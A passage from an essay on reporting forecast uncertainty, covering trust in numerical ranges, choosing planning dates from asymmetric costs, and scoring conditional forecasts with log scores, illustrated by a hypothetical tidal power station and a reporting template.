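Small rounding errors also grow when a forecaster multiplies estimates. In Lewis's example, rounding the risk of a famine from 12% to 10% shifts every later calculation based on it by a sixth. A forecaster can round the final figure for readers but should keep the exact one for her own calculations.

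Numerical ranges reduced readers' trust only slightly in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, although officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments, in which people read short news-style texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change, with the uncertainty expressed in words or as a numerical range. Readers' prior opinions about the subject did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

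*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. In it, 10,519 people saw COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have made the numbers seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

Average reactions to a range can hide opposite ones. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. These experiments also concern present facts, mostly with modest ranges. None of them tested a forecast like "between 2027 and some time after 2050", which might well seem evasive.

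For listeners with no statistical training, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A reader of his essay proposed giving three dates, by which the chance of its arrival is 25%, 50% and 75%, since American universities already publish applicants' test scores in a similar way. Either would convey more of the forecast than a single year, though another reader doubted that most of his friends could follow three figures.

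### Planners who need a date

A planner often needs a single date, because a ministry has to put one in a contract. But the right date depends on the consequences for her of being early or late, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

Suppose each year of being ready too early costs a, and each year of being ready too late costs b. The plan with the lowest expected cost is to be ready by the date when the probability that the event has already happened is a/(a + b). If being late costs nine times as much as being early, that probability is 10%. For the forecast with a median of five years and an 80% interval of 2.6 to 9.5 years, a planner should then be ready in 2.6 years. If early and late cost the same, she should be ready in five years, and if being early costs nine times as much, in 9.5 years. A forecaster who publishes only her median doesn't give readers with unequal costs the information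 they need to choose a date.

A wide range is useful for identifying reckless plans, though some critics complain that it is uninformative. Ord compares a minister who picks the date he likes from a wide range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A range can also narrow without new evidence about the work itself. The engineer's overall interval for Corvana is 2.7 to 15 years, but once she learns that the magnets will keep coming, it narrows to 2 to 7.3 years.

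### Conditions as excuses

Conditions can protect a forecaster from being wrong. If the forecast date passes, she can say that funding fell short or that a supplier failed to deliver. Several reasonable conditions can also make a forecast unlikely to apply. Five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, will all hold only about 33% of the time.

A forecaster can prevent this by naming each condition in advance, giving its probability and saying who will judge whether it held. Vague conditions, such as AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, need the most care because people could argue for years about whether they held. A condition such as the arrival of magnets can be checked in customs records.

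Giving a probability for the condition also lets a judge score part of the forecast when the condition fails. If Corvana's supply closes, nobody will learn whether 70% was right, but the judge can still score the engineer's 40% for the condition and her forecast for the case where it fails.

The logarithmic score suits this purpose. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and worse forecasts score further below zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls it the only score that is consistent with conditional probability. If the supply stays open and the station is finished in time, the engineer scores ln 0.4 = −0.92 for the condition and ln 0.7 = −0.36 for the station. The total, −1.27, equals the score for her 28% forecast that both would happen. The Brier score, which uses squared errors, gives 0.45 if the two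 forecasts are scored separately and added, but 0.52 if they are scored as one joint forecast.

Now suppose that a rival agrees with both of the engineer's conditional forecasts but gives the supply a 90% chance of staying open. The supply closes and the station is late. He can fairly say that his 70% was never tested, but he still has to answer for the 90%:

| | Score for the condition | Score for the station | Total |
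|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | −0.62 |
| Rival | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 | −2.41 |

The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a zero chance to something that then happens. I think this is a fair warning against saying "never", as President Truman did about the Soviet bomb, though some people consider it a flaw.

One station can't show whether the engineer forecasts well. You need many forecasts whose conditions were met to check whether events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For a process that happens only once, those have to be her forecasts of other things.

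### A reporting template

Before filling in a template, a forecaster has to choose an endpoint, and the easiest one to measure may not be the one that matters. When a critic objected that Ord's idea of transformative AI was too vague to verify, Ord replied that a precise endpoint, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, could depend on the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matters to anyone preparing for AI. For a power station the choice is easier. Here is the engineer's forecast for Corvana, with the durations converted into dates:

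| Item | Corvana's first tidal power station |
|---|---|
| Main forecast | 34% chance of completion by the end of 2031 |
| Start | 1 January 2027, with the money already approved |
| Endpoint | The station supplies the grid for 30 days in a row, according to the grid operator |
| Tracks | Foundations, turbines and the undersea cable, all in parallel; turbines are the bottleneck |
| Exchange rate | Doubling the number of turbine fitters would cut assembly time by about a quarter (λ = 0.4) |
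| Main condition | Magnet imports continue without a break of more than three months until the turbines are complete, according to customs records; 40% chance |
| If the condition holds | 70% by the end of 2031; median late 2030; 80% interval early 2029 to spring 2034 |
| If it fails | 10% by the end of 2031; median mid-2036; 80% interval end of 2031 to early 2045 |
| Overall range | Median late 2033; 80% interval autumn 2029 to mid-2042 |
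| Left out | Cancellation by the government; a 5% chance of this would lower the main forecast to about 32% |
| Confidence | Moderate if imports continue, because similar stations exist abroad; low if they stop, because nobody on the island has made magnets |
| What would change it | The supplier's decision on export licences in March 2028, which would move the main forecast towards 70% or 10% |
| Change since last year | Down from 46%, because the chance that imports continue has fallen from 60% to 40%; the conditional forecasts are the same |
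| Interests | The engineer advises the company building the station |
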